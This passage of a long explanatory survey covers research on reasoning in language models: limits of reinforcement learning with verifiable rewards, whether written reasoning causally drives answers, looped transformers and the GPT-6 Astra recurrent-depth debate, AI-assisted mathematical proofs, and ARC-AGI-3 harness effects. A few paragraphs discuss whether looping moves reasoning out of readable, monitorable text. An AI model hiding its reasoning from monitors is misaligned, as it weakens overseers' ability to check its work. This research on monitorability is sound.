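Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tested prolonged reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

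That seems to conflict with the decline between 150 and 450 rounds in the table above, but the decline may come from repeating the same problems rather than from long training itself. Yue and colleagues' training set had only 2,000 problems. With 128 problems in each round, their longest run went through the set about 29 times, while DeepSeek went through its questions only 1.6 times.

Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit by choosing problems according to each model's current ability. They worked with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated three steps three times:

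1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the software sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. The model learns from 20 to 43 solutions written by a stronger model. These cover problems that it can barely solve and problems just beyond its reach.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty that includes problems it can't yet solve and usually some that it can.

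On three mathematics tests, the graded training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the graded training, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before.

The supplied solutions make this result hard to interpret. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model expands what a network can solve. Cai and colleagues used very few such solutions, but they did not compare their models with ones given the solutions without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have built on the solutions, or the solutions may account for much of the gain.

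Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of one standard set of problems in one attempt. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% on the same set for the older Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training. The test settings may have lowered the models' scores, and training could then have raised them partly by adapting the models to those settings. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

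Temporary worked examples can also help get training started. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Q, a programming language used in finance that rarely appears in public code. The starting model had been trained on Q but solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. The researchers then repeated the training, placing two worked examples before half of the problems at first and gradually reducing that share to zero. The resulting model solved 26.3% without any examples in the prompt.

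This method used the same network and reward as ordinary GRPO, so the low score of 5.0% came from a failure to learn. With a different training algorithm, however, the method lowered scores on two of five puzzle tasks.

### How far the evidence reaches

Part of the disagreement is about when a very rare success counts as an ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that a problem unsolved in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the problems that seemed to become solvable after training. But random typing would also produce any proof given enough attempts, so results at the largest values of k, the number of attempts, are also weak evidence about ability.

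Making a model more reliable at single steps can also let it solve long problems it couldn't solve before, as with the 20-step proof described earlier. This improvement is hard to detect with benchmarks that the base model can already solve within 256 attempts.

The papers' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Ordinary RLVR on a fixed set of mathematics problems mostly makes a model more reliable, but it can also make the model lose rare solutions. RLVR can also teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the model already knows the individual skills, practises on problems that combine them, and succeeds often enough at the start. The experiments with invented functions support this more strongly than the mathematics tests do, because the experiments control what the model had already learned.

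Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. By its stated settings, the longest run in the table above generated about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used. The leading laboratories don't publish full details of their training problems or release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't draw the same curves for them. The laboratories may have found ways to keep rare solutions and supply suitably graded problems, but outsiders can't tell from a finished model's high score how much of its ability came from RLVR.

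### Whether the written reasoning matters

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR teaches a model to use the reasoning steps it writes before answering. They used 40 tasks and mainly a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They cut off the model's reasoning after each token, made it answer at that point, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is just as likely with hardly any reasoning, the written steps had little effect on it.

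Accuracy generally rose during RLVR, but the influence of the reasoning on the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. By the end of training, it was close to zero on 18. Training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better on tasks where the reasoning had little influence and gave another model few clues to the answer.

On those tasks, RLVR had improved what the network could do without written steps. This is consistent with the bounds on a single forward pass, because a network can still learn a better one-pass method for tasks within those limits. A higher score and a longer chain of thought therefore aren't enough to show that a model used the extra serial steps.

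The reasoning consistently became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In geometry problems, for example, the model calculated slopes and intersections that led to its answer. When it rearranged grids of numbers, its reasoning often shrank to a vague plan even as its accuracy improved.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the written steps matter more: training the model on a small number of good worked solutions before RLVR, or adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer. With the added reward, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR.

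## Models that run their layers more than once

Training does not change a network's depth, but a looped transformer performs more serial steps without extra parameters by running some of its layers several times for each token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth, and OpenAI reportedly uses it in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

### How a loop works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, has one of the simplest looped designs. As Raschka describes it, the model uses one stack of 22 layers twice:

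1. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, as for any transformer.
2. The lists pass through layers 1 to 22.
3. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1 and passes through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
4. The model predicts the next token from the result of the second round.

Each token therefore passes through 44 layers in sequence, although the model stores the weights of only 22. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) writes the general rule as

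h⁽ʳ⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, …, R

Here f is the repeated stack of layers, R is the number of loops, and h⁽ʳ⁾ is the internal state (the list of numbers at each position) after r loops.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also tests alternatives to repeating the whole stack. Some designs run the first and last layers once and repeat only a group in the middle. Others run each layer several times before moving on to the next. The effective depth is the number of layers that run once, plus the number of repeated layers times the number of loops. For example, a model with four layers that run once and eight that run five times has an effective depth of 44.

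With many loops, the model can lose information about its original input. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) solves this by adding the input back in at every loop. Without that step, the model's errors grew quickly once it ran more loops than it had used in training.

Looping saves memory for weights but not computation. Running the layers twice takes about as long as running a model with twice as many layers. The model also has to store separate attention data for each loop so that later tokens can refer back to it. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried sharing this data between the two loops, which halved the storage but made the model worse.

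A looped model can't compute anything that an ordinary model of the same effective depth couldn't. An ordinary network with 44 layers would do exactly what Nanbeige does if layers 23 to 44 had the same weights as layers 1 to 22. The bounds on a single forward pass still apply if the number of loops is fixed, since the theorems showing that looped models can exceed those bounds assume that the number of loops grows with the problem.

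### What a loop carries and what a token carries

Loops and written steps both let a result from a high layer reach a low one, but loops carry far more information. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put the final layer's state at roughly 100,000 bits and a token at about 17. Seventeen bits are enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 131,000, while a state of 6,000 numbers with 16 bits each comes to 96,000 bits.

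In the cup game, a model might assign some probability to both the left cup and the middle one. If it writes "left", the next step starts from that word. A loop can pass on both possibilities with their probabilities, and a later round can narrow them to one.

The comparison makes written steps look weaker than they are. The 100,000 bits are a capacity, and nobody knows how much of it a model uses. Later tokens in an ordinary transformer can also use the internal states of earlier tokens, though information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. Written steps also allow much longer serial computation, because a model can write thousands of tokens, each with a full pass through the layers, while most looped models run only a few loops.

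### From the Universal Transformer to open models

In 2018, the Universal Transformer applied the same block of layers repeatedly. Interest revived around 2023, and several groups have since released looped language models. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* lists the number of loops in some of them.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | Up to 64 in tests |
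| Ouro | 2025 | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 2026 | About 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, of which each token uses 2 billion | 2 |

The larger version of Ouro has 48 layers, so four loops give it an effective depth of 192. A related design from 2025, Mixture-of-Recursions, learns to give harder tokens more passes than easier ones.

The newer models use fewer loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model, but not by enough to justify the extra computation. Training can also break down as loops are added. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) traces such failures to internal values that grow out of control and to unstable weight updates.

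### What OpenAI has said about Astra

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) describes the method as a way to make models cheaper to run. He adds that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

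Jakub Pachocki responded on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) explains that this depth counts the layers of computation that must run in order (serial depth).

His statement leaves a lot open. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, the number of layers in Astra, or how many times Astra repeats them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, and quotes Ryan Greenblatt's point that the statement would be true even if OpenAI could easily increase that number later. Safety researchers worry that more looping would leave less of a model's reasoning in readable text. However, in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found no evidence that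 looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

### Longer questions answered at once

Early tests suggested that Astra could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes without writing out any steps, while earlier models could do this only for problems that take a person two or three minutes. Subramani found this hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement and at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training. To check, he wrote 24 new prompts, gave them to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and told both to answer immediately. He ran most prompts 20 times and a couple 50 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

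One prompt asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. A longer version replaces sake with the national drink of the country with a red disc on a white flag. Astra scored 100% on both versions, while Sol scored 0% on the first and 5% on the second.

Another set of prompts shows how accuracy changes as the chain gets longer. In the shortest version, the model must recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. In the longer versions, the model must first work out that the city is Belgrade from a description of it as the national capital farthest down a certain river.

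| Where the question starts | Steps needed, by a plain count | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol manages two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Both models scored zero on a short coded message that they had to decode from one example.

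Subramani says the tests were unsystematic and the tasks unrealistic. He gives no margins of error, and he thinks some of the hop counts on his charts may be off by one. He allows that Astra may sometimes reach an answer without doing every step, though he thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions. The 540 samples cover only 24 questions, several of them variants of each other, so they are better evidence about these particular chains than about multi-hop questions in general. But Sol's scores are so low that the difference between the models can't be due to chance.

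### Did looping cause the improvement?

Subramani now leans towards the view that looping helps a lot with two-hop questions, even if it adds little depth. An ordinary model can't look up the second fact if it stores that fact in a lower layer than the first. A looped model runs the lower layer again, so it can look up the second fact on the next pass. A model that runs 32 layers twice could therefore be better at combining facts than a model of the same depth with 64 different layers. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies how later loops redirect the lookup when Ouro answers two-hop questions.

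But the order in which a network stores its facts can't be the whole explanation, since correcting the order didn't help the ordinary model that Balesni and colleagues tested. Looping might help in some other way, for example by training the same layers both to produce an intermediate answer and to use it.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter written reasoning. He thinks stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they backtrack less and need less text. His example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. Elsewhere he calls looping "a tiny architectural tweak" and expects the same effect from making a model larger.

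This argument is mainly about how much a model writes before it answers, so it doesn't directly explain how a model can answer a five-step question without writing anything first. Subramani reports that OpenAI's explanation is greater intelligence rather than recurrence, and he makes a similar complaint about it. He argues that some specific mechanism must let the model do more lookups in one pass.

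Better training could provide that mechanism, because Greenblatt's tests showed that an ordinary model can have enough layers for more lookups than it usually manages from memory. Gemini 3 Pro also scored far higher than older models on Greenblatt's questions, and it has not been reported to use loops.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra writes the shortest reasoning of the frontier models it compared and often settles routine calculations without writing them out, which fits both explanations. Astra also differs from Sol in its training and probably in its size, and it is much stronger on tasks that allow written steps, such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Comparing the two models therefore can't isolate the effect of looping. Researchers would need to compare a looped model with an otherwise identical one without loops.

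### Loops compared with extra layers

Huang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison made such comparisons in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026). They started from ordinary transformers with 0.8 and 1.3 billion parameters and trained each design on the same amount of text. They measured how well each model predicted new text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

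| Design | Time per token | 0.8 billion parameters to start with | 1.3 billion parameters to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.0× | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Twice the layers | 2.0× | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| Three times the layers | 3.0× | 0.789 | 0.756 |
| Two loops | 2.0× | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| Four loops | 3.9× | 0.795 | 0.764 |
| Final state passed to the next token | 1.1× | 0.798 | 0.762 |

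Running the layers twice gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from doubling the number of layers, with roughly half the parameters. Further loops helped less. Four loops did slightly better than doubling the layers but took almost twice as long, and tripling the layers did better still in less time than four loops. Looping therefore suits developers who are short of memory, but adding layers gives more improvement for the same amount of computation.

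The last row of the table shows a different kind of recurrence, in which the model passes its final internal state to the first layers at the next token, alongside the token itself. Serial computation can then continue from one token to the next without going through a written word. This matched or beat doubling the number of layers and added only about 10% to the time per token.

Training is difficult because each position has to wait for the one before it. This is the trade-off between fast parallel training and serial computation that Merrill and Sabharwal described. Huang and colleagues approximated the process with a few parallel passes, two on average, each using the states from the previous pass. They measured only text prediction, and they say it is not yet known whether the benefits carry over to reasoning or to larger models.

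Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how much looping helps from 116 training runs with one, two, four or eight loops. Running layers r times helps about as much as giving them r^0.46 times as many parameters. Two loops are equivalent to 1.38 times the parameters and four loops to 1.89 times, compared with 2 and 4 times if each loop were as good as a new set of layers.

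The benefit also depends on when the loops are added. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, models that learned to loop during their main training beat the same models trained without loops, while repeating the layers of a finished model usually made it worse. In one exception, *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) repeated some middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct without changing any weights and raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.64 points.

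### How far added depth can go

Vegesna and Dahal, of Q Labs, argue that developers have neglected depth. Frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, although developers have increased most other quantities by orders of magnitude. In Q Labs' experiments, language models of fixed width kept improving up to 128 layers, even though they were trained on only a billion tokens. Very deep networks didn't train properly unless the researchers fed the output of an earlier layer back in at regular intervals. Q Labs also added layers partway through training.

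With both techniques, the models needed 1.6 times less computation than standard ones to predict text equally well, at a training budget of 10^20 operations. Vegesna and Dahal project a 3.1-fold saving at 10^26 operations. This projection is far less certain than the measured saving because it extends to a million times the budget they tested and depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 and 0.1168.

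The clearest results on reasoning come from tiny models trained for one kind of puzzle. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced InfiLoop, a looped model with just 7 million parameters. After training on variations of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, it solved 97.9% of a separate set of very hard ones. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved none. On ARC-AGI-2, InfiLoop scored 13.6%, compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These language models date from 2025 and had no special training for the puzzles, so the comparison shows that a small network can solve such puzzles by taking many serial steps, but doesn't show that it reasons better overall.

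InfiLoop was meant to fix a fault in ordinary looping, which can destroy correct work. In one comparison, a similar model with plain loops solved 62.2% of the Sudoku puzzles after 468 layers of computation but only 58.1% after 1,872. It had overwritten many digits that it had already got right. InfiLoop instead accepts only part of each new result:

new state = old state + γ × (proposed state − old state)

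The model learns to set γ, a number between 0 and 1. Before the puzzle is solved, γ averages about 0.40. When a loop completes the puzzle, γ jumps to 0.91, so the model keeps nearly all of the new result. Over 36 further rounds, InfiLoop lost none of the puzzles it had solved.

Its gains from extra depth still shrink quickly. On a fixed sample of puzzles, accuracy was 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.74% after 24,960. The last step used more than six times the computation and raised accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Plain looping can also fail less badly. A plain looped model that the team retrained with its developers' published recipe scored 83.65% after 24,960 layers.

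### A concession or a saving in cost?

What is known about Astra fits an effort to cut costs better than an admission that the standard design was holding OpenAI's models back, though sceptics can raise that possibility. Looping gives a developer part of the benefit of extra layers without storing more weights, and recent open models use only two loops because that is enough to be effective and takes the least compute. If OpenAI had seen a lack of depth as the main obstacle to reasoning, it could have built a model much deeper than GPT-4, but Pachocki says it has not done so.

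But OpenAI also had a reason to limit Astra's depth, since it wanted to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra's modest depth therefore doesn't show that more depth wouldn't help much. Vegesna and Dahal's results suggest that more depth could help, at least in small models.

Looping also does little to settle the broader objections to language models. It doesn't add the kind of built-in symbols Marcus wants or give a model the experience of the physical world that LeCun thinks it needs. Supporters of scale can easily accept looping, because running the same layers again is a general way to use more computation.

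Subramani's explanation, if correct, would be a bigger concession. Two networks of equal depth could differ greatly in how well they learn to combine facts, depending on whether their layers repeat. The standard design would then cause some of the failures on multi-hop questions, even though it could in principle represent the right answers. OpenAI could test this by training a smaller version of Astra with and without loops, at the same effective depth and on the same data, and giving both Subramani's questions.

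## What deployed systems have achieved

A deployed system combines a model with everything its developer has built around it, so its results rarely show which part accounts for them. They can still show that a certain kind of reasoning is possible. For example, a single correct proof of a hard theorem refutes the claim that such systems could never produce one.

### Three open problems in mathematics

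In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question he posed in 1946. A square grid has nearly 2n such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements with somewhat more, but conjectured that the maximum could grow only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

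On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without a paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and holds that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this puts the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from the predicted number.

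Checking the proof took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. They ran the proof through several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes Michael Rubinstein's own check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on.

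On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians are still working out how to explain the argument to one another. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen statements without proof.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which map each vector in a space to a vector in the same space. A rotation of three-dimensional space, for example, leaves every vector on its axis unchanged. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must likewise map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. According to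 the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The Riemann proof is the most relevant of the three to long chains of dependent steps. Uncorrected errors would normally ruin an argument this long, but Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model using it can find its mistakes and try again. Kambhampati recommends this kind of external checking, and the million-move Tower of Hanoi run also depended on catching errors at each step. The bounds on a single forward pass don't apply to a proof that a model writes out.

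Certification shows that the theorem is true, but not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a mathematician can do with a model and a proof checker than of what a model can do alone.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 games work

Games with unknown rules test a different kind of reasoning, because the player has to discover what the problem is before solving it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 such games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. The games use no words or numbers and assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents.

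Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private, and the foundation made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones. It splits them equally between a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for its competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed. It calls the games 100% solvable by humans on that basis, but this doesn't mean every person can solve every game.

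The score measures how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 5 weighted five times as heavily as level 1.

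Because of the squaring, a low score can be misleading. In a five-level game, a model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people do scores only 25%.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can write any number of reasoning steps before each move. The games therefore test what a model can do with written steps rather than in one forward pass. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among frontier models, at 0.50%.

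### Two settings that tripled a score

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the ARC Prize foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The foundation first looked for the cause of such scores in the models' reasoning. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that did so well elsewhere.

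OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found another cause in the harness that connected the model to the games. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids.

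OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction, which summarises the model's earlier work when the record gets too long. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol now completed all six levels.

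The theory of written steps helps explain why. Deleting the written reasoning after each move is like erasing the ball's position after every swap in the cup game. The model then has to reconstruct the lost information, and it may fail.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the comparison is informative because the weights and architecture stayed the same. The architecture therefore did not cause all of the original shortfall. The harness may not explain all of it either, since Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI put at about 48% on these games.

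François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, accepted settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

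Software made for the games can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the weights, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. The scores are self-reported, and they are biased upward because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

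A high score on public games may not carry over to new ones. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Its standard harness now let every model choose which notes to carry forward. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's features for keeping hidden reasoning and compacting the record. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the scores on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying.

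| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from how the adapter preserved the rest of the record. Each game takes many moves and Astra produces new text for every one, so a score of 96.7% doesn't mean that it solved the games in single forward passes.

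Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels when run at maximum effort with the adapter. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved.

The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, a very large improvement in two months. Many reports used Astra's 99.9% instead, but as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, that score came from a different harness than Sol's.

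Later models show a similar split. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores under both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only a standard-harness score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a higher score for Fable 5.2, presumably obtained with an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
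| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model uses its provider's features. The harness can therefore change the models' ranking on reasoning as well as their scores.

Some models perform poorly even with the harness. In ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the older test with fixed puzzles, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Models can evidently become good at inferring a rule from examples without becoming good at exploring an unfamiliar game.

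Competitors in ARC Prize 2026 greatly improved the performance of open models. They had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use the strongest commercial models. In the results the foundation announced on 4 December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The winning ARC-AGI-2 score a year earlier was 24.03%.

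*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics processor. The model tested ideas about a game by taking short runs of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it could read later. The best version scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

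Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one of the submissions chosen for ARC-AGI-3 switched after six hours to weights from additional reinforcement learning. The paper credits the result to many choices in design, training and how the model was run, and says no single component was decisive. Others in the competition also worked on better memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper on giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code.

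### Symbols that a model writes for itself

Astra's notes are the result most relevant to Marcus's argument. While playing, the model invented a compact notation for each game. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms in a certain order. In another it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

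P works as a variable here, the kind of symbol Marcus thinks a mind needs. He has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. Zeng and colleagues' harness arguably supports his view even more strongly, because a model with the same weights scored far higher once people made it write explicit programs.

Astra was apparently not given its notation. ARC Prize's standard harness offers every model the same minimal interface, and the foundation had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. A general model had apparently learned that symbols are useful and how to invent suitable ones. If OpenAI specifically trained Astra to keep such notes, people supplied the idea, but learning still produced the skill. That fits Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

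Astra went further when it could run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its tools together.

Both sides can accept that symbols help and still disagree about whether engineers must build them in. Marcus is more concerned with how well the ability carries over to other kinds of tasks. He expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He also wanted to know whether it could complete any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

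ARC Prize accepts part of this criticism. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Other tests gave mixed results. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which was the same as its predecessor. Astra made fewer false statements and improved at long knowledge-work tasks, but did worse at reasoning over long texts. The two versions of GPT-6 described earlier, which lost track of swapped and incremented variables, also show that good notation in one setting doesn't guarantee reliable bookkeeping in another.

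Results in mathematics can't settle Marcus's question, because a program can check a formal proof completely. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argued in April that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. The Riemann proof fits that description well. The games fit it less well, because the model starts without knowing the rules or the goal, but they still show clearly when it has completed a level.

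### What these successes leave unexplained

ARC Prize ran the same model with both harnesses, which isolates the effect of the harness unusually well. No public comparison isolates the effect of architecture or training in these systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed. Astra also reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. Its improvement over Sol under the standard harness could come from one or more of these.

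Training data raises a similar problem, because a developer can generate huge numbers of puzzles that resemble a test and train a model on the ones it solves. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the ARC colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Private games reduce the risk for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't check whether a laboratory trained its model on similar games.

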